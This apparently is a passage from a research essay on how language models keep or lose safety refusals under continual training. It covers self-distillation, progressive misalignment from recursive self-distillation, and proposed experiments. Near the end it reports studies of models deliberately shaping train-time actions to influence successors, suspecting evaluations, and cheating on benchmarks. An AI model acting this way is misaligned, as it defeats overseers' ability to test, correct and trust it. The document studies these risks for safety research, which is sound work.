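The result may also not apply to safety, because the tests covered knowledge, reasoning, programming, following instructions and truthfulness, but not refusing dangerous requests. Bach and colleagues' results with the KL penalty suggest that a small change in a model's answers to maths problems does not guarantee a small change in its refusals.

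Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which a collection of legal documents does not provide. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, replaced the reward with examples of good answers. The same model acts as student and teacher, but only the teacher has an example answer in its prompt. The student writes its own response and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. They call this self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). *iSDFT* (2026) traces the name to an earlier, different method in which a model rewrites the training answers in its own style before learning from them.

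They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks and measured its average score on six tests of earlier abilities. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning followed by distillation from the original model on general prompts, which is explicit rehearsal with a reference copy. Each cell shows accuracy on the new task, then the average score on earlier abilities, both in per cent.

| Training | Tool use | Science | Medicine |
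|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.9 / 65.5 | 32.1 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.2 / 56.0 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then rehearsal | 63.1 / 63.7 | 66.0 / 60.2 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.6 / 65.4 | 70.2 / 64.5 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

In these tests, preventing the damage worked better than repairing it afterwards. Instruction following, the closest of the six abilities to trained behaviour, declined the most. Ordinary fine-tuning on the science task reduced its score from 74.3 to 35.3. Rehearsal then raised it to 52.9, while SDFT kept it at 66.8.

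SDFT also works mainly by reducing interference. Its teacher is a moving average of the student's recent weights, so it keeps no permanent record of the old model. When Shenfeld and colleagues used the frozen original as the teacher instead, training was stable but the model learned less, and using the current student made training unstable.

A model gets some rehearsal of an old behaviour if that behaviour appears in its answers to the new task. In one experiment, a model that normally wrote long explanations was trained on medical examples containing only final answers. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its average response from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens, while SDFT reduced it only to 4,180. The SDFT student repeatedly practised writing explanations, so this was explicit rehearsal of that habit. Ordinary medical or legal questions would give a model no such practice at refusing.

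Later work suggests that self-distillation is less dependable when a model learns several tasks in sequence. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a related method in which the teacher receives feedback on the student's attempt, and reported that it balanced learning and forgetting better than standard reinforcement learning. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) then trained models with the two methods on maths, science, tool use and programming in turn.

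Self-distillation raised accuracy on difficult maths problems from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent after the first task, but by the end of the sequence accuracy had fallen to 34.4 per cent. Accuracy on tool use ended at 9.9 per cent, down from 48.9 per cent before any of this training. Standard reinforcement learning made smaller gains at first but finished above the original model in every category tested. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from a model's own answers is not enough to prevent forgetting. How the training changes those answers also matters, and a teacher that corrects every token can change the model much more than a single reward for the whole answer.

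## How rehearsal from a model's own activity goes wrong

When a model rehearses from its own activity, its weights produce the activity that then changes them. This loop needs no stored data, but nothing outside it corrects mistakes. Strong memories can crowd out weak ones, small errors can build up from round to round, and rehearsal can preserve unwanted behaviour as easily as useful behaviour.

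In an experiment from October 2026, language models trained on their own answers came to comply with most harmful requests, even though their answers were safe at the start. This happened only when the teacher changed along with the student, so it is not evidence against distillation from a frozen reference copy.

### Runaway growth

An attractor network that rehearses by settling from random states reaches its strongest memories most often. Each rehearsal strengthens the memory and makes the network more likely to reach it again. One or two patterns end up taking all the rehearsal and dominating the network, which *Control of consolidation in neural networks* calls runaway consolidation.

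Runaway growth begins when strong memories are rehearsed more than in proportion to their strength. Suppose two memories share ten rehearsals per synaptic lifetime, and each rehearsal adds 0.3 to a memory's strength. With equal shares, both settle at 1.5. If each memory's share is proportional to its strength, the gap between them stays the same. If each share is instead proportional to the square of the memory's strength, memories that start at 1.55 and 1.45 reach 2.25 and 0.75 after three lifetimes, and 2.86 and 0.14 after five.

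*Control of consolidation in neural networks* compares three remedies. Suppressing transmission through the connections that are being strengthened works best, probably because the strengthening then doesn't make a memory more likely to be rehearsed next. Limiting the size of the connections or partly unlearning the dominant patterns helps less.

The same thing can happen within a single memory. *Differences in the consolidation by spontaneous and evoked ripples* simulates fast replay of a sequence stored in a chain of neurons. Replay without outside input further strengthens the strongest connections, leaving a sparser version of the memory. With outside input, weaker connections grow too, but the memory loses some of its timing.

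In implicit rehearsal, each memory can grow out of control by itself, even though memories don't compete to be replayed. This happens with the symmetric learning rule. Wei and Koulakov's working rule limits the growth because part of it weakens connections.

Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli, in *The temporal paradox of Hebbian learning and homeostatic plasticity*, describe a related problem in the brain, where Hebbian learning alone leads to runaway activity. In recent models, homeostatic plasticity as observed in experiments seems too slow to prevent this. Wei and Koulakov's brake responds to correlations over about a tenth of a second, so it may be fast enough. However, they also limit overall firing rates with a component that varies over hours, which could be too slow.

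Rehearsal from its own activity may make a language model more confident. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied self-distillation in which the teacher sees the solution to a maths problem and the student does not. Without the solution, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 13,054 tokens per problem on average, including about 183 words such as "wait" and "perhaps". With the full solution in its prompt, it wrote 1,873 tokens, including about nine such words.

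Fine-tuning the model on 800 of its correct answers lowered its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The score fell from 54.8 per cent to 51.0 per cent when the answers were long and hesitant, and to 20.2 per cent when they were short and confident. Expressions of doubt seem to help the model correct its mistakes, and the confident answers taught it to skip this step.

If the teacher's weights follow the student's, each new teacher may start out more confident than the last. Kim and colleagues found that a frozen teacher performed better than a moving one. But even with a frozen teacher that was given full solutions, self-distillation cut the same model's AIME score by about 40 per cent. Freezing the teacher can stop confidence from building up from one teacher to the next, but it does not make the teacher's answers suitable for a student that lacks the solution.

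### Accumulated error

Suppose a network of +1 and −1 neurons renews a memory by storing its latest version again, and each round flips 1 per cent of the values at random. The memory matches the original in about 68 per cent of neurons after 50 rounds and 57 per cent after 100, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. If the network copied from a stored original every time, the match would stay at 99 per cent.

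An attractor network does better than this at first, because settling repairs small errors in its activity. But settling can't repair errors that have already reached the weights, because the network then settles into the altered pattern. Noise-driven rehearsal has the same weakness, because it stabilizes a memory's strength but not its content.

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) shows how this problem arises in self-distillation with a moving teacher. The change in the gap between student and teacher over one update has two parts:

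change in gap = effect of the student's step + effect of the teacher's movement

The student's step can only narrow the gap between student and teacher or leave it unchanged, but the teacher's movement can widen it. If the student's step narrows the gap by 0.02 and the teacher's movement adds 0.03, the gap grows by 0.01 even though the gradient step was correct. Shenfeld and colleagues saw this effect in practice when they used the current student as its own teacher. Small random changes in token probabilities affected the next answers, which affected the next update, and training diverged.

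In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) varied how often the teacher copied the student. They trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions and gave feedback to the teacher but not the student.

| When the teacher copied the student | Test accuracy after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Every step | No score, because training broke down |
| Every 2 steps | 22.5% |
| Every 3 steps | 67.3% |
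| Every 20 steps | 62.9% |
| Every 50 steps | 75.5% |
| Never | 69.7% |
| Partly, by 4% at every step | 71.3% |

When the model was copied to the teacher at every step, its answers exceeded 8,000 tokens by step 10 and reached 16,908 by step 14. Guo and colleagues conclude that the teacher needs periods when it is completely frozen. The extreme cases support this, but accuracy did not rise steadily with the interval between copies, so the evidence for any particular interval is weaker.

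Copying the student into the teacher every 50 steps was the best schedule over 100 steps, but in a longer run it led to a collapse at step 189, after which accuracy fell to zero. Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to a single copy made while the student was temporarily drifting. The new teacher then reinforced the drift, and no older copy remained to correct it. The partial-copy teacher avoided collapse, but its student's accuracy fell from a peak of 79.8 per cent to 71.3 per cent by step 300.

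Their remedy is to copy the student only if its reward has improved since the last copy and its longest answers are not unusually long. This gave 80.6 per cent at step 300, with three copies. However, the reward is a poor check on whether safety is preserved, because it measures success at chemistry and a student could pass while its refusals were weakening.

Freezing the teacher also has a drawback. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, warns that a frozen teacher soon becomes obsolete because it takes no account of the student's progress. This matters when the aim is to learn a new task, but a teacher meant to preserve old behaviour is useful because it does not change.

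### Safe answers that led to unsafe models

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, tested how safety is affected when the teacher changes during training. In recursive self-distillation, as in SDFT, the teacher is the same model with extra text in its prompt. Here that text is only a short cue, and after each update the changed model becomes the next teacher.

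The training set was 20 harmful requests. Two open models, Phi-4 14B and Qwen3 14B, initially refused all of them or gave answers that the researchers judged safe. The cues included "Excellent" and "I like Owls". Neither is an instruction to comply, and adding them to the original models' prompts left compliance about the same or lowered it.

The researchers then tested the trained models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other harmful requests. When the teacher wrote the answers and the cue was "Excellent", compliance rose from 26 to 94 per cent in Phi-4 and from 31 to 97 per cent in Qwen3. This took only four passes through the 20 requests (80 updates) for Phi-4 and six (120 updates) for Qwen3. The owl cue had a similar effect, raising Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89 per cent.

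The effect was smaller in on-policy training, where the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied only the probabilities. Compliance reached 47 to 57 per cent with "Excellent", and 73 per cent in Qwen3 with the owl cue. A control cue, "Do not help with my request", lowered compliance or left it near its starting level. So recursion alone is not enough to make a model unsafe, and the choice of cue affects compliance even when the cue's meaning is unrelated to the request.

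Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this effect progressive misalignment. For each run, they chose the training stage with the highest harmful compliance on a separate set of questions, so their figures describe the worst case. They excluded stages at which more than 5 per cent of answers were nonsense, which the models eventually reached if training continued. The selected models did no worse on tests of school maths and following instructions, so a developer who checked only general abilities could miss the problem.

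Feedback from a simulated user had a milder effect. The user, played by another model, praised Qwen3's answers and accepted its refusals. Compliance rose from 31 per cent to as much as 64 per cent when the teacher wrote the answers and 55 per cent when the student did. In the on-policy version, the simulated user had to respond positively to every answer, so it would also have praised unsafe answers once they appeared. That praise can explain why the decline continued, but not why it started.

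Larger models were more vulnerable. The researchers trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with "Excellent" as the cue and the teacher writing the answers. Compliance fell slightly in the smallest model and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest. The small models complied more often to begin with, which left less room for an increase, but this can't explain the whole trend. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that text in the prompt changes a larger model's predictions more, which gives the student a stronger signal to learn from.

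Training the model only on randomly generated benign prompts, such as a question about the number of days in a leap year, did not cause misalignment, but mixing these prompts with harmful ones did not reliably prevent it. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after training on 20 prompts with the cue "Excellent".

| Share of prompts that were harmful | Phi-4, teacher writes | Phi-4, student writes | Qwen3, teacher writes | Qwen3, student writes |
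|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.1% | 26.1% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| 75% | 99.3% | 79.3% | 88.3% | 48.6% |
| 50% | 93.5% | 98.3% | 83.6% | 48.1% |
| 25% | 89.6% | 74.9% | 71.7% | 14.0% |

Qwen3 became safer in one case, when only a quarter of the prompts were harmful and the student wrote the answers. In every other case, compliance rose sharply. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the increases as smaller than with harmful prompts alone, but four of the six mixtures made Phi-4 more compliant than harmful prompts alone did, perhaps because the training settings differed. They also found that some benign prompts caused misalignment on their own, so harmless content does not guarantee safe training.

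### What changes when the teacher is frozen

The most informative control kept the teacher frozen at the original model. The teacher still received the cue "Excellent", and the student still learned from the same 20 safe answers, but compliance did not rise. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers slightly reduced compliance. Therefore, neither the answers nor a single round of learning from the cue caused the original rise.

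A simple calculation suggests why freezing the teacher matters. Suppose that once in 10,000 attempts, a model begins its reply to a harmful request with a word that leads to compliance, and that the cue doubles the odds of that word. A safety test of ordinary size would not detect the change. A student that learns from a frozen teacher ends up at about one in 5,000 and stays there. If each student instead becomes the next teacher and the cue doubles the odds every round, the probability reaches 9 per cent after ten rounds and 62 per cent after fourteen.

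The real process is less regular, since a cue's effect can change as the model changes. But the calculation is consistent with Abdel Sadek and colleagues' hypothesis that recursion amplifies a small shift caused by the cue. They measured how far the model's token probabilities had moved from the original and found the largest changes in the first few tokens of the answer, where a model usually begins to refuse or comply. The hypothesis doesn't yet predict which cues are dangerous.

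The table compares this procedure with the two forms of rehearsal that it most resembles.

| | Recursive self-distillation | Distillation from a reference copy | Rehearsal by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The current model, with a cue | The old model, without a cue | None |
| How the target changes | After every update | It stays fixed | – |
| Inputs | Mainly harmful requests | Any probe inputs | Random noise |
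| Limit on drift | None | The reference copy | Stable points for strength only |

Without a cue, a model that learns from its own current outputs has a gradient of zero on average, so its behaviour doesn't tend to change. A cue makes the teacher's outputs differ from the student's, and this difference persists because the teacher changes as the student learns. Training towards a fixed reference copy without a cue instead pulls the model back to its old behaviour.

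The experiment tested explicit rather than implicit rehearsal, because the model practised answering harmful requests throughout. It began by rehearsing its own refusals, but what it rehearsed gradually changed. Benign prompts failed to prevent misalignment, but this is little evidence about probe inputs, because the student learned from the moving teacher on those prompts too. Nothing in the training represented the original refusals. The researchers did not test whether benign prompts would protect refusals if a frozen copy of the original model supplied the answers.

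The frozen-teacher control is encouraging, but it used only one cue and one form of training, and the model was not learning a new task at the same time. It shows that this particular failure occurs only when the teacher changes during training. It does not show that a frozen teacher always preserves safety.

Noise-driven rehearsal is closer to the recursive procedure in that it has no record of the original memory. A small but consistent bias in the noise could act like the cue and push every renewal in the same direction. This can't happen in Wei and Koulakov's model because they assume that the noise is independent in each neuron and equally strong in all of them, but that assumption might not hold in a real network.

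### Preserving the wrong things

Even perfect rehearsal would preserve wrong memories along with right ones, because the equation for an unvisited pattern has no term for whether the pattern is true, useful or still wanted. A pattern the network learned by mistake would last as long as a correct one of the same strength. Spurious states come from the same weights as the real memories, so a process that preserves those weights can also preserve the spurious states.

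An outdated memory is a particular problem because storing its replacement does not necessarily remove it. Both could remain at the upper stable point until something pushed the old one below the transition, and the noise does not selectively weaken the old one.

A reference copy likewise preserves old behaviour whether or not the developer still wants it. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer some computer-security questions that it used to refuse. If those questions are among the probe inputs, distillation penalises the new answers just as it would penalise the loss of a necessary refusal. The developer can remove those questions or correct the teacher's responses, but must first identify the behaviour that should change. A reference copy also does not screen the new training data, as LwF's collapse on partly harmful data showed.

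Checking the quality of self-generated data may not preserve a behaviour that the check doesn't test. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents problems and learns by solving them. After this training, the model's rate of safe behaviour in safety tests fell to 63.5 per cent. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model only on the correctly solved problems, the rate was even lower, at 52.25 per cent, so bad data seems an unlikely cause. Training on correct solutions can improve a model's problem-solving without reinforcing its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

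Self-generated data also gives the model some influence over what it rehearses. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes signs that a model might use such influence deliberately. In ordinary behavioural tests that did not mention training, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely in future models, and took this into account when deciding how to act.

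Judging from its reasoning, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting the goals its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could reason in the same way and produce answers that preserve them. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and reasoning about the training process during reinforcement learning. The transcripts came from evaluations, so they do not show that GLM-5.3 has shaped a successor, but they give developers a reason to examine the reasoning behind self-generated examples, as well as the examples themselves, before training on them.

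## Experiments that would tell the two mechanisms apart

A language model may keep its refusals through new training for at least three reasons. The training may have included explicit rehearsal of the refusals, training on unrelated material may have renewed them through shared weights, or the model may have changed less. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to control independently whether the old behaviour appears during maintenance and whether the correlations that could renew it are intact. If the behaviour survives without appearing during maintenance, but fades when only the correlations are scrambled, implicit rehearsal is maintaining it.

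Nobody seems to have run all four combinations in any network, so the design is a proposal. Wei and Koulakov ran part of it in their attractor network, and other groups have run parts in language models.

### What to measure

The two mechanisms lead to different expectations on five measurements.

| Measurement | Explicit rehearsal | Implicit rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the old pattern or behaviour appear during maintenance? | Yes | No |
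| What happens if the experimenter removes it? | The memory fades | The memory survives |
| What happens if the experimenter scrambles correlations but keeps average activity? | The memory survives | The memory fades |
| Does survival depend on a threshold in initial strength? | Only if the network has to reactivate the memory by itself | Yes in Wei and Koulakov's model, probably not with a reference copy |
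| How does the cost grow with the number of old behaviours? | Roughly in proportion | Slowly, until the behaviours interfere with one another |

The first measurement needs a rule for when an old pattern counts as appearing, because implicit rehearsal also leaves faint traces in activity. In an attractor network, a visit could be any moment when the overall activity is closer to the old pattern than to the one the network is supposed to be recalling. The experimenter should record the faint traces too. With Wei and Koulakov's parameters and 1,024 neurons, the fluctuations typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 with a pattern the network never stored, and about 0.17 with a pattern stored at the upper stable strength. A full visit would give a similarity close to 1.

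In a language model, distillation can rehearse refusals even when the training text contains none, because the reference copy may give some probability to "I can't help" at a point where the text continues differently. Besides checking the text, the experimenter therefore has to log the probability of common refusal openings and run one version of the experiment that leaves those words out of the loss.

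If rehearsal is implicit, the strength above which an unvisited pattern grows should change with the noise. Finding such a threshold is weak evidence on its own, because the cell assemblies in Fauth and van Rossum's model also have to be strong enough to reactivate. By equation 18, an unvisited pattern that starts at a strength of 8.5 initially loses strength at a rate of 1.0 per synaptic lifetime when the noise amplitude is 0.1118, but gains it at a rate of 0.9 when the amplitude is 0.125. The same change in noise should have little effect on a pattern that the experimenter makes the network visit on a schedule. This test needs a longer synaptic lifetime than the 200 seconds Wei and Koulakov used, because chance fluctuations of about 0.2 would obscure a threshold this close to the starting strength. Ten times the lifetime would reduce them to about 0.06.

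If keeping 100 patterns takes no more simulated time than keeping 50, the network can't be visiting each one in turn. But an increase in time could fit either mechanism. For example, some behaviours in a language model may depend on directions in which the probe inputs hardly vary, and distillation would need more steps to protect those behaviours.

### The design in a small attractor network

The experimenter stores an old pattern above the transition strength and lets the network spend most of its time in a newer one. In half the runs, the network also visits the old pattern at regular intervals. The experimenter scrambles the correlations in half of the runs with these visits and half of the runs without them. The table shows what should happen to the old pattern under each of four hypotheses.

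| Old pattern | Correlations | Only explicit rehearsal works | Only implicit rehearsal works | Either is enough | No rehearsal is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited | Intact | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Visited | Scrambled | Survives | Fades | Survives | Survives |
| Never visited | Intact | Fades | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Never visited | Scrambled | Fades | Fades | Fades | Survives |

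Wei and Koulakov's equations predict the results in the "either is enough" column, as long as the visits are frequent enough. Those in the "only implicit" column would require a learning rule that ignores steady activity and responds only to fluctuations around it. If the old pattern survives in the last row, either the weights are not decaying or the run was too short.

Scrambling has to destroy implicit rehearsal but spare explicit rehearsal. Shuffling each neuron's activity over the whole run would destroy both, because it would mix moments from visits to the old pattern with moments from the new one, and the learning rule would never receive the complete old pattern. The experimenter should therefore shuffle only within each visit, and only the fluctuations around the steady rates. One way is to delay each neuron's fluctuations by a different random amount, several seconds or more, before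 passing them to the learning rule. Each neuron keeps its average rate and the size and rhythm of its fluctuations, but the neurons' activity no longer rises and falls together. The network itself keeps running with the original activity.

Scrambling should affect an unvisited pattern the same way as switching off the noise (equation 18). If the pattern starts at a strength of 9.67 and the experimenter stops scrambling after 10 seconds, its strength will be about 9.2 and the pattern should recover. After 40 seconds of scrambling, its strength will be about 8, and the pattern should not recover even if the experimenter restores the correlations.

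Another test would replace the fluctuations with ones recorded from a second network that holds a different memory at full strength. If Wei and Koulakov's mechanism is correct, the first network should acquire that memory without its activity entering the corresponding memory state. The new pattern should pass the transition after about 450 seconds, and from then on the first network's own noise should be able to maintain it. A theory in which noise merely keeps synapses generally healthy would not predict this.

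Each run should end with a recall test, in which the experimenter corrupts part of the old pattern and checks whether the network restores it. Ten networks per condition would be enough to detect a clear effect. If nine of the ten kept the memory in one condition and one of ten did in another, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in a thousand experiments.

Wei and Koulakov's simulations with noise effectively cover the third row. Their run without noise comes closest to the fourth, but switching off the noise removes both the fluctuations and their correlations, so it can't show that the correlations in particular matter.

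An earlier study, *Coherent noise enables probabilistic sequence replay in spiking neuronal networks* (2022), changed correlations separately from the amount of noise. It compared noise that was independent in each neuron with noise that neurons shared, both at an amplitude of 26 picoamperes, and included runs in which synapses continued to change. It measured how often a network replayed learned sequences, so it doesn't show whether memories last. The correlations also came from outside the network, whereas in implicit rehearsal the network's own connections have to produce them.

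### The design in a language model

The experiment starts with two copies of an open model. Both receive the same general training, but one also receives safety training while the other gets the same number of harmless examples instead. A frozen version of the safety-trained copy serves as the reference. The experimenter then trains the safety-trained copy on a new task, such as school maths, while penalising differences from the reference on probe inputs unrelated to safety.

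The experimenter can include the old content by adding harmful requests and the reference copy's refusals to the maintenance data, or remove it by leaving them out. Scrambling the content is harder. Pairing each probe input with the reference copy's answer to a different input would keep the average output, but it would also teach the model to ignore its input, which would damage all of its behaviour.

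The second copy offers a way round this. Let s₀(x) be the scores that the copy without safety training gives to each possible next token after text x, and let s(x) be the reference copy's scores. The difference

d(x) = s(x) − s₀(x)

is what safety training changed at that point in the text. With intact correlations, the model learns to match s₀(x) + d(x), which is simply the reference copy. With scrambled ones, it learns to match s₀(x) + d(x′), where x′ is another text chosen at random. Suppose safety training raised the score of "however" by 0.4 in one text and lowered it by 0.2 in another. Swapping the two changes leaves the average at +0.1 but breaks the link between each change and the text that produced it. Only the effects of safety training are scrambled, so the model's general language ability should suffer much less.

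The table shows what is predicted to happen to the refusals. In all four conditions, any harmful requests present keep their correct refusals, and scrambling affects only the unrelated probe inputs.

| Refusals in maintenance data | Effects of safety training on other responses | Only explicit rehearsal works | Implicit rehearsal works too | The penalty only limits change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Intact | Kept | Kept | Kept |
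| Present | Scrambled | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Removed | Intact | Lost | Kept | Partly kept |
| Removed | Scrambled | Lost | Lost | Partly kept |

The last two rows matter most. If the model retains refusals equally well in both, the reference copy's responses carried no specific information about refusing, and the penalty protected refusals by limiting change across the whole model.

Refusals might survive scrambling even if implicit rehearsal is at work, because scrambling preserves the average effect of safety training, and Blank and colleagues found that much of a hidden trait can pass through a single constant shift in a model's activity. A fifth condition would check for this by using the copy without safety training as the teacher, so that the target is s₀(x) alone. If refusals survive with scrambled changes but not with this teacher, the average shift is enough to preserve them.

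The fifth condition is also a control. Its teacher, which has no safety training, limits change about as much as the reference copy does but pulls the model towards answering harmful requests. If the model kept refusing these requests equally often under both teachers, it would be very hard to argue that the reference copy was rehearsing refusals.

Published experiments cover some of these conditions. Alssum and colleagues compared dark experience replay (DER), which included old refusals, with Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which did not. Askin and colleagues used an unsafe teacher, but to corrupt a safe model, not as a control. None of these experiments scrambled the teacher's responses.

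### Making the comparison fair

All the conditions should use the same text, preferably written by people or by the copy without safety training. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) prompted a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase ordinary text, then trained a student on the paraphrases. The student's preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. Text written by the safe model might therefore carry traces of its safety training into conditions meant to have none, and reading the text would not reveal them.

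The conditions also have to match in how much the model learns and how much its weights change. Otherwise, a strong penalty could protect refusals just by preventing learning. The experimenter should train each condition at several penalty strengths and learning rates, then compare refusals among runs with the same accuracy on the new task and the same total change in the weights. Recording how much the model's answers changed on the new task would also help, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that this predicted forgetting better than weight changes did.

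This requires a larger test than the 500 maths problems that Alssum and colleagues used. With 5,000 problems, the standard error would fall from about 2 percentage points to about 0.6.

The experiment should also compare low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with training all the weights, since LoRA may make hidden transfer easier. It should use models whose weights are public because, as Nief and colleagues point out, OpenAI does not disclose the training procedure behind its fine-tuning service.

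The safety tests must not be used in maintenance, even to choose the penalty strength. An experimenter who tries ten strengths and reports the one with the best safety score has in effect fitted the method to the test. It would be better to choose the strength using one set of harmful requests and report results on another set that covers different subjects.

The final tests should also cover behaviours close to the one the experimenter hopes to preserve. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures how often a teacher's trait raises the probability of a different trait in the student, and finds clusters of traits that transfer to one another. A reference copy might similarly preserve a general tone of caution while the model loses the ability to tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. Tests of over-refusal and honesty would help detect this.

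I would add a few arbitrary habits that the experimenter plants before the experiment, such as ending every answer about bridges with a question.

Such habits appear in no other data, so it is easy to verify that they have been removed from maintenance. Adding more of them shows how the maintenance needed grows with their number.

### The nearest existing experiment

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, compared several ways of preserving old tasks and tracked how the network's internal activity changed under each. They trained image classifiers from scratch on 100 ImageNet categories, divided into 20 tasks of five categories each. One group had plain training, and the others used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), LwF or replay of 300 stored images per category. Each condition had ten independently initialised networks.

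After every task, Si and Qin showed the network the same held-out images from the first task and recorded its activity at several stages of processing. Their main measure of drift is one minus the average cosine similarity between an image's activity after the first task and after the last. It is 0 if the activity keeps the same direction and 1 if the old and new directions are unrelated.

With plain training, the network learned each new task but quickly lost the earlier ones. Replay preserved the earlier tasks best, but activity in the network drifted steadily as it learned more. LwF preserved them less well than replay, and activity drifted at an intermediate rate. EWC with a very strong penalty kept activity almost frozen, but the network learned later tasks poorly.

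Si and Qin also trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 18 tasks, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus or opposite to it. With replay, accuracy on almost every earlier task stayed at 95 per cent or above. But the correlation between a trial's activity at two points in training fell to 0.59 when those points were furthest apart. Each unit's average activity was more stable (about 0.63) than the timing of its activity within a trial (about 0.43). EWC and LwF did not work reliably enough in these networks for a comparison.

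Every unit in Si and Qin's recurrent networks received random noise, and plain training still overwrote the earlier tasks. This fits the argument that noise without a target cannot preserve a memory under gradient descent, although they did not vary the noise to test it.

Their most useful experiment for present purposes is an intervention. They kept replay but added a penalty for moving the first task's activity away from its original values:

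total loss = replay loss + λ × average squared movement of the old activity

Stronger penalties reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task intact, but lowered accuracy on new tasks. Si and Qin caution that the penalty may restrict learning for reasons unrelated to drift, so the result does not show that drift itself helps a network learn.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a similar intervention for language models. It preserves the internal structure involved in refusing. After training on harmless maths data, Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed much safer with this method than with ordinary LoRA. The method may similarly limit how well models learn the new task. In one of the paper's comparisons, maths accuracy was 63.5 per cent with RefusalGuard and 72.5 per cent with LoRA.

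Si and Qin's intervention shows that measuring drift can't show which mechanism preserves a memory. Replay is explicit rehearsal with or without a strong penalty, but it produces little drift with the penalty and a lot without it. Low drift can also occur without any rehearsal, as it did with EWC.

Drift also doesn't necessarily mean that anything important has changed. Suppose two images produce the activities (1, 0) and (0, 1), and later training rotates both by 60 degrees. Each then has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its old version, so the drift is 0.5. But the two activities are as distinct as before, and if the output weights rotate by the same angle, the network gives the same answers. Something similar seems to have happened with replay. In the three later stages, a measure of the relations among images was still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks, where 1 means unchanged,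 while the similarity of individual activities fell substantially.

Si and Qin say that they did not match the methods for retention, new learning or total weight change, and call for experiments that do. Their code is public, so a first step would be to weaken the EWC penalty until the network learns new tasks as well as it does with replay. The next step would be to add distillation on unrelated images, with intact and scrambled responses. Measuring drift as well could then show whether two methods that preserve behaviour equally well do so in different ways.

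### Models that suspect they are being tested

A strong language model might change its behaviour because it suspects a test, unlike an attractor network or an image classifier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

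A model that considers whether it is being tested may not change what it does. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

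Models don't necessarily behave better in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

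peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, got a different result by adding one line to a task, which told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author describes this quick experiment as very tentative. If it holds up, two closely related models can differ greatly in how they respond to the same hint.

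If models behave differently when they suspect a test, that would be a serious problem for the two-by-two design, because the conditions might affect how often a model suspects a test as well as how much it retains. Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 60 per cent otherwise. If it suspects a test 40 per cent of the time, its measured refusal rate is 74 per cent. If a different maintenance method makes it suspect a test 90 per cent of the time, the measured rate rises to 91.5 per cent, although the model is no more likely to refuse in either situation.

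Random assignment to conditions would not remove this effect, because the maintenance itself could cause the change in suspicion. The experimenter should instead run each safety test with no description, with a plain statement that it is a test, and with correct and incorrect statements of its purpose. If the difference between intact and scrambled correlations is similar across these versions, suspicion is a less likely explanation. If the model writes out its reasoning, the experimenter can also compare how often it mentions being tested in each condition, though a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

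Small open models are the best place to start, since they are cheaper to train many times and probably less likely to detect a test. The planted habits also help with this problem, because a model is unlikely to treat a question about bridges as a safety test. If a maintenance method preserves refusals but not the habits, the experimenter should check whether the model refuses only when a prompt looks like a test.
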